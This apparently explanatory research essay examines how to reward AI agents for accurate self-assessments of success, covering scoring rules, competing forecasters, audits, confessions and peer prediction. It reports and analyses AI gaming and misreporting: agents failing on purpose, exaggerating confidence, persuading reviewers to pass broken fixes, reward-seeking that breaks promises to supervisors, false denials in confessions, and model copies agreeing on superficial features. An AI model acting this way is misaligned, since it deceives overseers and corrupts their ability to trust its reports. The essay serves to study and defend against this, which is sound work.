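A programmer who mistook the negative penalties for a bug and replaced them with zero would bring back the original problem. The honest agent would then receive an average penalty of about 0.03, while an agent that always failed and reported 0 would receive no penalty.

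With two attempts, the penalty is (c − Y₁)(c − Y₂), the product of the report's two errors, where Y₁ and Y₂ are each 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the attempts are independent, this product averages (c − p)², the squared gap between the reported and true probabilities of success. The Brier score squares the error on a single result, so its average also depends on how random that result is. With more attempts, the penalty is the average product of errors over all pairs of attempts.

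Boeken and colleagues prove that if an accurate report exists, any estimate of the gap works as long as it is right on average, even if it is very noisy. They also give a version for amounts, such as a project's cost. They checked the formulas on simulated data but did not train an AI system with them.

### A heavier penalty

Suppose the agent's reward is the share of its attempts that succeed, minus k times the estimated gap. If the agent has a chance p of success and reports it honestly, its expected reward is p, whatever k is. If it lowers its chance to q and reports q, its expected reward is only q, so it never gains by planning to fail. This means k can be 10 or 100, whereas with the ordinary Brier score any weight above 1 made planning to fail worthwhile for some agents. Improving a low chance of success also raises the expected reward more: going from 5% to 10% adds 0.05, compared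 with 0.0075 under success plus Brier.

A heavy weight also limits exaggeration when the report affects the outcome. In the example where the company gives more computing time to a more confident agent, the chance of success is p(c) = 0.49 + 0.3c and the only accurate report is 0.70. Success plus Brier led the agent to report 1. With a weight of 10 on the gap, its expected reward is

0.49 + 0.3c − 10(0.7c − 0.49)²,

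which is highest at a report of about 0.73, when the true chance is 0.71. With a weight of 100, the best report is about 0.703. Without any reward for success it is exactly 0.70, but the agent then has no reason to try.

The heavier weight also makes the honest report easier to find in training. Under success plus Brier, it took nearly 40,000 attempts with each report to show that an honest 0.7 earns more than 0.8. With two attempts per report and a weight of 10 on the gap, it would take about 8,000.

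If the company scores only the bugs it assigns, and assigns those the agent rates at 0.5 or more, an agent with a chance of success between about 0.32 and 0.5 still gains by claiming 0.5. When several forecasts would each come true if made, as with the bank run, the gap penalty is zero for all of them, so it gives the forecaster no reason to avoid the harmful ones.

### When attempts are not independent

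Repeating a task removes only the luck that differs between attempts. Suppose the agent can't distinguish two equally common kinds of bug, and succeeds in 80% of attempts at one kind and 20% of attempts at the other. Its honest report is 0.5. But attempts at the same bug tend to succeed or fail together, so the average penalty for this report is 0.09 instead of zero. With a weight of 10, an honest agent expects 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and would do better to fail every time and report 0. If every attempt at a bug gave the same result, the penalty would be the Brier score, and a weight above 1 would again be unsafe.

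For the same reason, the method doesn't work for a fix the agent has already written. Rerunning the same tests on it gives the same result. The report has to come before the work and describe how often such attempts succeed.

The company could instead group different bugs for which the agent reported the same probability of success. This makes the results closer to independent and avoids repeating work. But an agent that succeeds 70% of the time overall could then report 0.7 for every bug without penalty, and its reports would be useless for choosing which fixes to check.

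A heavy penalty can also make the agent hold back after it has reported. Suppose it reports 0.3 and then finds that the bug is easy and it could succeed 90% of the time. With a weight of 10, succeeding that often would earn it 0.9 − 10 × 0.6² = −2.7. It earns the most, about 0.33, by succeeding 35% of the time. Only a weight of 0.5 or less completely rules out holding back. The company can make this harder by starting each attempt afresh and not showing the agent its report, though a capable agent might guess what it reported.

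Training algorithms such as GRPO already run each task several times, but here every attempt would have to follow the same report and get the same support. When an attempt has real consequences, there may be only one to observe.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

A second forecaster can replace the repeated attempts. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson proposes giving each forecaster its own score minus its rival's. Under the Brier rule, a forecaster that reports c against a rival that reports d expects

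(d − p)² − (c − p)².

The term p(1 − p) cancels because both forecasters predict the same outcome. An outcome that is easier to predict improves both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains an advantage. Each forecaster's best report is still p, and if both are honest, each expects a score of 0 whichever option the principal takes.

Hudson describes an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A single forecaster scored on accuracy does best by predicting exactly 70%, and the patients get no extra care. Asking for separate forecasts with and without extra care doesn't solve this. The forecaster can report a risk of 90% without it and 95% with it, which makes the care look harmful. The hospital then withholds the care, and the forecaster scores well because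 a 90% risk is more predictable than a 20% one.

With two competing forecasters, this lie is unstable. If both claim that the risk with extra care is 95%, either can switch to the honest figure of 20%. A hospital that acts on the more hopeful forecast will then provide the care, and the honest forecaster expects to gain 0.75², or about 0.56, at its rival's expense.

Hudson's main theorem covers a principal who judges each option by the most favourable forecast for it and takes the option that looks best. The forecasters must all have the same information. In any equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the principal takes the option it would choose if it knew the truth, and every forecast for that option is honest. Hudson also proves that if the score treats all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition guarantees this. That second result does not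 cover success plus Brier, which favours one outcome. However, success plus Brier requires the principal to say how much each outcome is worth, which can be difficult when there are many.

The principal can choose a response without getting a separate forecast for each one. It can divide the responses into two groups, ask the forecasters about each group, and repeat this with the better group until one response remains. With 1,000 responses, this takes about ten rounds.

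Hudson's toy experiment used small neural networks that predicted eight outcomes for each of eight actions. Without competition, the networks became very accurate about the action a simulated principal took, because they steered the principal toward predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions fell, and the principal's results stopped improving. With competition, both accuracy and results kept rising. For networks that had already learned to manipulate, competing against an exact copy worked only about as well as removing the incentive to do so, while competition between two slightly different predictions by the same network worked better.

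The shared information matters because an uninformed rival that always reports 0.5 would not change the other forecaster's incentives. Its Brier penalty is 0.25 whatever happens, so subtracting its score only adds a constant. Hudson leaves the case of forecasters with different information as an open problem.

For a coding agent, competition works best if the rival sees the agent's report c before making its own. If the rival correctly works out p(c), the chance of success given that report, its error is zero and the agent's expected score is −(c − p(c))². This is the same as the gap penalty, but it requires only a single attempt.

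But the agent also does the work, so it can beat its rival by changing the outcome. Suppose it has a 70% chance of fixing a bug, and the rival, who hasn't seen its report, predicts 0.7. If the agent tries to fix the bug and honestly reports 0.7, its expected score from the competition is 0. If it fails on purpose and reports 0, it gets 0.49. Under the Brier score alone, it would gain only 0.21 by failing, so the competition more than doubles the gain.

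A reward of 1 for success is enough to prevent sabotage, because honest work then earns 0.7. Doubling the weight on the competition makes sabotage the better choice again, since it then earns 0.98. In general, with a weight of k on the competition, failing earns kp² and honest work earns p, so an agent gains by failing if p is above 1/k. The strongest agents now have the most incentive to fail, because their failures surprise the rival most. If the rival expects sabotage and reports 0, the agent gains by fixing the bug. Hudson's theorems don't cover this case, because the forecasters in them influence events only through their forecasts.

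### Scoring only the reports that nobody reads

A report can't influence anyone who hasn't read it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) therefore proposes rewarding an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, just for the answers that nobody reads. In a small random share of cases, an automatic system stores the answer unread, waits for the event, and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule. In all other cases, people read the answer and the oracle receives a reward of 0. The oracle therefore does best by giving the answer that would be accurate if nobody read it.

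Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network's error fell to zero only in the cases where nobody read the prediction. For a company that would have earned 6, it learned to predict 6, and the profit rose to 7.8 when people read that prediction. Only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true after people read it.

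The same difference appears with the coding agent. Suppose the company gives it a standard amount of computing time in the unread cases, and its chance of success is then 64%. The agent does best by reporting 0.64. When the company reads that report and sets the computing time accordingly, the chance rises to about 68%. The company can correct for the difference if it knows how computing time affects success.

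Even when its report is hidden, the agent controls its own work, so under the Brier score it can still fail on purpose and report 0. If the company adds a reward for success only in the unread cases, the agent has no reason to work whenever it can tell that someone has read its report. If the company always gives the reward, the agent again has a reason to exaggerate. For example, with 10% of reports unread and their scores multiplied by ten, it would report about 0.78 instead of 0.64.

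Someone must also produce a result in the cases where nobody reads the forecast. To score a forecast about a medical treatment, a hospital would have to test the treatment without reading the forecast. People also shouldn't ask a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first might then predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the world model the system uses for planning, so the company doesn't have to hide any real answers.

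### Fines for misreporting

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit to the ordinary score. The forecaster risks a fine, and the expected fine grows with the distance between its forecast and p, the chance of the event before the forecast has any effect. In one of Chan's two models, the actual chance moves part of the way from p toward the forecast. The coding example fits this model: p is 0.7 and the chance moves 30% of the way, so p(c) = 0.49 + 0.3c.

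Chan proves that with any strictly proper score, no finite fine makes the honest report best unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1. If the forecaster exaggerates by a tiny amount d, its score improves roughly in proportion to d, while the expected fine grows only with d². A small enough exaggeration therefore always gains more in score than it loses to the expected fine. But a heavy fine keeps the exaggeration small. Under the Brier score, the coding agent would report 0.85 with no fine, about 0.711 if the expected fine were five times the squared exaggeration, and about 0.701 if it were fifty times.

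Chan suggests removing the exaggeration entirely by replacing the score with a flat payment and keeping the fine. The forecaster then gains nothing by changing the outcome, but an agent paid this way also gains nothing by doing its work well. Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm, and that the audit requires some knowledge of p. For an AI system in training, a fine is just a lower reward, so knowing p is the harder problem. One way to estimate p is to have the system attempt the task repeatedly.

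The chance before the forecast may also be the wrong target. In Chan's other model, extreme forecasts pull the chance toward one half, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay home. If the candidate starts with a 90% chance, the forecaster avoids the fine by announcing 90%, but the announcement lowers the candidate's chance to about 64%.

### Asking another model

The company can also divide the work, rewarding the coding agent only for success and asking a separate model for the probability of success. The coding agent then gains nothing by making its failures predictable, and the forecaster can't write a bad fix. The forecaster's report can still change the outcome, but the forecaster doesn't need a reward for success. The company can therefore use the gap penalty alone, so the forecaster scores best by reporting accurately. The coding agent may still try to make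 its work look promising if a confident forecast brings it more computing time.

The loss is whatever the coding agent knows about itself that an outsider can't learn. For short questions, this loss appears to be small. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained two large models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, to predict their own and each other's success on a broad multiple-choice exam. When the models saw only the questions, Llama's predictions were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's were 78.2% accurate, and neither had an advantage in predicting itself. When they also saw the answers, Qwen was better at predicting both models, probably because it knew more of the right answers.

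Past results mattered more than which model made the prediction. Xiao and colleagues trained a much smaller Qwen model on the records of eight models, and it predicted their success 2.2 percentage points better on average than separate predictors trained on one model each. It also worked well for models it hadn't seen, but less well for new kinds of questions. Blandfort and Pawar found something similar for behaviour in general. When models were given a record of their own past behaviour, their predictions correlated at 0.19 with their later behaviour, compared with 0.28 for an outside model given the same record.

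These comparisons might hide some private knowledge, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. A forecaster can therefore predict another model's success well by judging whether it would succeed itself. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this with simple classifiers that predicted a model's success from its own internal states or from another model's. Across all questions, the model's own states gave no consistent advantage. On questions that only one of the two models got right, they gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. The researchers think this difference comes from memory, since each model has memorized different facts.

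Studies disagree about how well models can explain or predict their own answers. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model was trained to predict how its own answers would change, and other models trained on the same data predicted those changes equally well. But in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations from other models that had given the same answer.

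Long tasks could be different, because an agent may learn a lot while it works. A separate forecaster can read the record of that work, but it probably needs training to use it well, since the untrained models that Kaddour and colleagues tested were overconfident even after reading the finished fix. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) instead describes a classifier that predicts a coding agent's success from its internal states when it chooses an action. This might recover some of the agent's private knowledge without rewarding it for a report, but training the agent on the classifier's output could teach it to change those states.

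All five methods take the recorded result as correct, so none of them stops an agent from influencing whoever judges its work. The table compares their effects on the other kinds of influence.

| Method | Prevents deliberate failure | Prevents misreporting to change the outcome | Prevents misreporting to get or avoid a task | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward and gap penalty | Yes, if attempts are independent and effort doesn't depend on the report | Almost, with a heavy weight | Partly | Several attempts after the same report |
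| Competing forecasters | Only with a large enough success reward | Yes, if neither does the work | Yes, if neither does the work | Forecasters with the same information |
| Scoring only unread reports | Only with a success reward | Yes, if there is no reward when people read the report | Yes, on the same condition | Hidden reports and an automatic check |
| Flat payment and fines | Yes, but gives no reason to succeed | Yes | Yes | An auditor who can estimate the true chance |
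| Separate forecaster | Yes | No, unless combined with another method | No, unless combined with another method | A forecaster that knows nearly as much as the agent |

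## When success is judged by an evaluator the AI can influence

The program that computes the coding agent's reward has only an evaluator's verdict to indicate whether a fix works. The evaluator may be a test suite, a human reviewer or another model. Under a proper scoring rule, the agent therefore does best by reporting the chance that the evaluator will pass its fix, which can be very different from the chance that the fix works.

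Suppose a fix really works with probability s, and the evaluator passes a share f of broken fixes and fails a share m of working ones. The chance of a pass is then

v = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f.

If 60% of the agent's fixes work, and the company's reviewers pass 30% of the broken ones and fail 5% of the working ones, then v = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.69. The agent's best report is 0.69, which looks honest but is nine percentage points above the true success rate.

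If the company knows how common these mistakes are, it can correct for them by solving the formula for s, which gives s = (v − f)/(1 − f − m) = 0.39/0.65 = 0.6. The problem is harder when the agent can change f. For example, it might learn to describe its work so persuasively that reviewers pass 80% of its broken fixes. The table compares this kind of persuasion with improving the work itself.

| | Fixes that really work | Broken fixes passed | Best report | Expected reward, success + Brier |
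|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 30% | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| More persuasion | 60% | 80% | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Better work | 91% | 30% | 0.89 | 0.79 |

The verdicts and reports are the same in the last two rows. A company that used its old error rates to correct the reports would conclude that 91% of the fixes work, when the true figure is still 60%.

A calibration test against the verdicts would show nothing wrong, because 89% of the fixes that the agent rates at 0.89 pass. The agent would even seem to forecast better than before, since its average Brier penalty falls from 0.21 to 0.10. Scoring several attempts after the same report doesn't help either, because the agent can persuade the reviewers every time.

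In this example, the scoring rule makes persuasion more rewarding. Persuasion adds 0.20 to the agent's expected reward when only success is rewarded, and 0.32 when the Brier score is added. If the agent reports truthfully, its expected reward rises with the chance of a pass, v, at a rate of 2v, compared with 1 for success alone. The Brier score therefore strengthens the incentive to persuade when v is above one half and weakens it when v is below. Persuasion also reduces the gain from better work. Raising the share of working fixes from 60% to 70% adds 0.09 to the expected reward at the start, but only 0.03 once reviewers pass most broken fixes.

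The effect is clearest when the agent knows that a fix is broken. Its best report is then 0.80, because such fixes pass 80% of the time. For a fix it knows to be good, its best report is 0.95. The good fix still gets the higher report, but a company that installs everything rated above 0.75 would install both.

### How easily evaluators are swayed

Many developers train language models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate responses. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgements, and train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

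An AI's self-assessment can sway a reward model. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that when the same response was given different confidence scores, reward models consistently preferred the version with the higher score, whether the response had been the better or the worse of its original pair. An agent with such an evaluator can raise its chance of passing by stating a higher number, so it has the same reason to exaggerate as an agent that gets more computing time for a confident report. The company can prevent this by hiding the number from the evaluator.

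Even when the number is hidden, though, the evaluator can still see a confident tone. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of a model's responses with the top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In conversations about products for sale, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

The clearest evidence on human evaluators comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one built from judgements of this task and one from general user preferences. For the programs, the reward depended on the two simplest tests, which imitated how people tended to check code. They then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each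 answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong work passed before training | Wrong work passed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

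The models' correctness hardly changed. The last two columns give values of f measured on tasks that the models got wrong both before and after training. If we use the programming values of f and take the other numbers from the coding example, the agent's best report would rise from 0.69 to 0.76 with no improvement in its work.

The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and argued for them more consistently. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the students wrote. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because the students spent an average of 558 seconds on programs written after training and 540 on those written before. When the researchers trained models on real correctness instead, wrong answers misled people far less often.

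Wen and colleagues also paid the evaluators according to their stated confidence, but deliberately did not use a proper scoring rule. For programs, a judgement made at 100% confidence paid $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, while one made at 75% paid $4 or $2. Answering "unsure" always paid $2. Someone with no idea whether a program worked could expect to earn an average of $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by answering "unsure". The researchers wanted to discourage people from staying undecided, and they warn against reading the stated confidence as a probability.

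These models are now old and had only about 7 billion parameters, and people with more time might have caught more errors. But models can also pass automatic tests, which many developers now use in training, with incorrect work. OpenAI acknowledges that its models sometimes take shortcuts while the final output still looks correct.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model can become more persuasive without representing its evaluator, because training reinforces whatever the evaluator accepts. It may also learn the more general strategy of working out what its evaluator rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model behaves just like an obedient one whenever the evaluator rewards what the developers want.

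To separate the two, the researchers changed what the model learned about its grader. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, set in a world where the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If each copy's code shifts toward the style that the grader prefers in its documents, the model gives the grader more weight than the user.

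Højmark and colleagues applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and invented EU laws. Results changed much less in comparisons that left out the grader.

They also tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. The model could then keep its word or use the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

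| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader.

Training that rewards cheating on tests had a similar effect. It raised the average shift toward the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

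None of these experiments involved self-assessments. But a model that treats the grader's approval as its target may answer "Will this fix work?" as if it had been asked "Will the grader pass this fix?", even when the company is asking about real success. The evidence that targeting approval becomes more common during training comes from a single run and mostly short tasks, so it doesn't show how strong the tendency is in released models.

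### Checks by an independent judge

Collecting more verdicts from the same evaluator won't solve the problem. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for an evaluator that passes all good work and possibly some bad work. If its verdicts would be the same whether or not some of the work it passes is bad, training proceeds identically and leaves identical records in both cases. A monitor that uses only those records therefore can't tell the two cases apart, and no correction based on the records alone can guarantee less bad work without sacrificing some good work. The proof doesn't apply to a programmer who reads the fix and brings outside knowledge to it.

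The company therefore needs a judge that the agent can't sway, such as an engineer who never reads the agent's summary and runs the fix under realistic conditions. Judging every fix this way would be expensive, but the company can choose a random 10% after the agent has submitted its work and its report, and give rewards only for those. Under success plus Brier, the agent then expects

0.1 × (2cs − c²),

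which is highest at c = s. The best report is 0.6, the real chance of success, and persuading the ordinary reviewers earns nothing. The program doesn't have to weight the scores by the chance of a check, because that chance is the same for every report. The judge also has an easier job than the auditor in Chan's model, since it only needs to find out whether the fix works, not how likely it was to work.

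If the agent can predict which fixes the judge will examine, it can work and report honestly only on those. If it can influence the judge, the verdict formula applies again, with the judge's error rates in place of the reviewers'.

If the program also scores the other 90% of fixes by their ordinary verdicts, which take no extra work to collect, the persuasive agent's best report is 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 0.86, so the checks achieve very little.

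A subtler mistake is to base the reward for success on ordinary verdicts but score the reports against the checks. Suppose every ordinary pass earns 1, and the program applies the Brier penalty only to checked fixes and multiplies it by ten because checks are rare. The persuasive agent's best report is now an honest 0.6, and its expected reward is 0.89 − 0.24 = 0.65. But it could submit a broken fix with a convincing summary and report 0. Reviewers would pass the fix 80% of the time, and the report would be exactly right and incur no penalty, so the agent's expected reward would be 0.80.

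The agent is again failing deliberately, even though its report is honest. With separate judges, the average weight on the Brier score can safely be at most 1 − f − m, which is 0.65 before persuasion and 0.15 afterwards. Without the multiplication by ten, the weight in this example would be 0.1, and the agent would do better to submit its real work. The company can also avoid the problem by having the same independent judge decide both rewards.

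Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested partial checks on two small Qwen models that had already learned to cheat on about a quarter of their attempts. A simple test graded every attempt, and a reliable checker examined roughly a third of those that passed. In the programming experiment, random checks of individual attempts hardly helped. By the end, the model was cheating on 46% to 56% of attempts with these checks, compared with 53% without any.

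The rewards may explain why. A passing attempt earned 3.5, an honest failure earned 0.5, and an attempt that the checker caught cheating earned −2.5. With a one in three chance of a check, cheating earned about 1.5 on average, still more than an honest failure. The checker would have had to examine more than half of the passing attempts to make cheating earn less. This problem disappears if unchecked attempts earn nothing, as in the design for scoring reports.

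Li and colleagues did much better by choosing which problems to check. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so it reinforces a cheating attempt most strongly when few others pass. Checking the problems with the fewest passes first reduced cheating to nearly zero within about ten training steps, with about half as many checks. Random checks also worked when the researchers weighted the corrections by the chance of a check. In the other experiment, on arithmetic puzzles, final accuracy was 6 to 12 percentage points lower with the weighted methods than with targeted checks.

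Targeted checks would distort self-assessments, because the checked problems aren't typical. A company could use targeted checks to discourage cheating and random checks to score the self-assessments. Li and colleagues assume that the checker's mistakes don't depend on the model, and they warn that training would push a model toward any blind spots the checker has.

### Rewarding confessions

An agent often has information about its own conduct that an evaluator would struggle to discover. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to get a model to disclose it. After answering, the model is then prompted to write a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, explains whether it followed each one, and mentions any doubts or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score trains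 only the confession, and admitting to a broken rule doesn't reduce the reward for the answer.

As with Ma and colleagues' separate rewards, the model gains nothing by failing on purpose so that its report will be accurate. But the original reward is still used to train the answer, so the model can keep cheating and confess each time.

OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all responses. If it had broken an instruction in half of them, for example, it would have failed to confess to nearly 9% of the violations. Most of the failures to confess came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. A confession can't reveal an error the model doesn't know about, although a stated probability could still reflect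 the risk of one.

The model might also fool the evaluator that judges its confessions. OpenAI examined this by using the same weak model to judge both answers and confessions. The tasks required sentences of particular lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. The answering model learned to write a false word count after each sentence, which often satisfied the judge. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting such failures in the answers, but the model came to admit nearly all of them in its confessions.

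Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the evaluator, so trying to trick it earns more reward on average. If the model is then asked to confess, a false denial may again have a 50% chance of fooling the judge. But the model can show exactly how it cheated, which is easy to verify, so the judge may accept an honest admission far more than half the time. Even if the judge makes many mistakes, honesty earns more reward as long as the judge accepts true confessions more often than false ones. In the verdict formula, this condition is 1 − m > f, where f is now the share of false confessions that the judge accepts and m is the share of true ones that it rejects.

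That condition is hardest to meet when the misconduct is subtle. If the judge would accept a false denial 99% of the time and a complicated but true admission only 95% of the time, the model gets more reward for the denial. Barak and colleagues point out that a model may also answer questions honestly but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about. In a later round of training, admissions became clearer on most tests but seemed to become less clear on one, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose. On that test, it often admitted giving wrong answers without saying why.

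Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, measured how large the reward for reporting a bug must be to make reporting it worthwhile. They asked models whether Python functions were correct. The answer "correct" earned a fixed reward without being checked, while "buggy" earned a reward only if the model supplied an input on which the function really failed. Reporting a bug earns more on average if its reward, multiplied by the model's chance of finding such an input, exceeds the fixed reward. One model's inputs worked 73.5% of the time, so the reward for a proven bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct".

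The researchers tested this threshold on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. The model ended up giving the unchecked answer nearly every time in most runs well below the threshold, but in none above it. Some models just below it recovered because they got better at finding proof quickly enough. A reward for bugs at three times the threshold was too high, and led two code models to call about half of the correct programs buggy. The researchers supplied the functions in this experiment, but a company could use the same approach by rewarding its agent for a test that the agent's own fix fails.

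Even with separate rewards, training one behaviour can affect the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that confession training adjusts the same parameters the model uses for ordinary work, so it could change how the model does that work. It instead proposes training an honest reporter in a small set of additional parameters that stay switched off while the main model writes its answer.

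### Scoring reports against other reports

It may be impossible to tell whether some work succeeded, such as a plan for redesigning a large program. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, a method for such cases that rewards each report for how well it predicts someone else's report.

Suppose 60% of an agent's plans are sound, and the company asks two models to review each one. Each reviewer forms the right impression 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If one reviewer has a good impression, the probability that the other does too is 0.71. If the first has a bad impression, that probability is 0.36. The company treats a report of "good" as a forecast of 0.71 that the other reviewer will report "good", treats a report of "bad" as a forecast of 0.36, and grades the forecast with the Brier score. If the other reviewer is honest,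 a reviewer with a good impression expects a score of −0.20 for reporting "good" and −0.33 for reporting "bad".

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this result. Everyone must start from the same probabilities, and each reviewer's private impression must carry information about the other's. If it carries none, a reviewer does at least as well by always giving the same answer. Honesty is only one of several stable outcomes. If both reviewers call every plan "good", each expects a score of −0.08, versus an average of −0.22 when both are honest.

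Later methods compare answers across many tasks, so that constant answers are no longer rewarded. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses one that tabulates how often two models give each combination of answers. With two possible answers, the method multiplies the share of tasks where both say "good" by the share where both say "bad", then subtracts the product of the shares for the two kinds of disagreement. The expected reward is proportional to the square of this difference. For the honest reviewers, the difference is 0.40 × 0.28 − 0.16 × 0.16, or about 0.086. For reviewers who always say "good", it is 0. If its peer is honest, a reviewer maximizes its expected reward by being honest, but it gets the same expected reward by consistently swapping the two words, because swapping only changes the sign of the difference.

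Copies of the same model are poor candidates for this method because their shared training makes them likely to make the same mistakes. If two copies always form the same impression, they agree even on the one in five plans they misjudge, so the second report adds no evidence. They may also earn more by judging something other than quality. Suppose half the plans are neatly laid out, and both copies can always tell which. If each says "good" for a neat plan and "bad" for a messy one, the difference is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, compared with 0.086 for independent honest reviewers. After squaring, the copies' expected reward is more than eight times as large.

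*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies a version of peer prediction to language models, scoring each one by how much its answer helps another model predict the answers of the rest, and reports that the method resists deception. Models from different developers should make less similar errors, but a persuasive agent can still mislead them. If every reviewer reads the same convincing summary of a bad plan, they may all call the plan good, and each report will predict the others well. The company can withhold the summary, but it still has to follow some of the plans through to real results to find out whether agreement means success.
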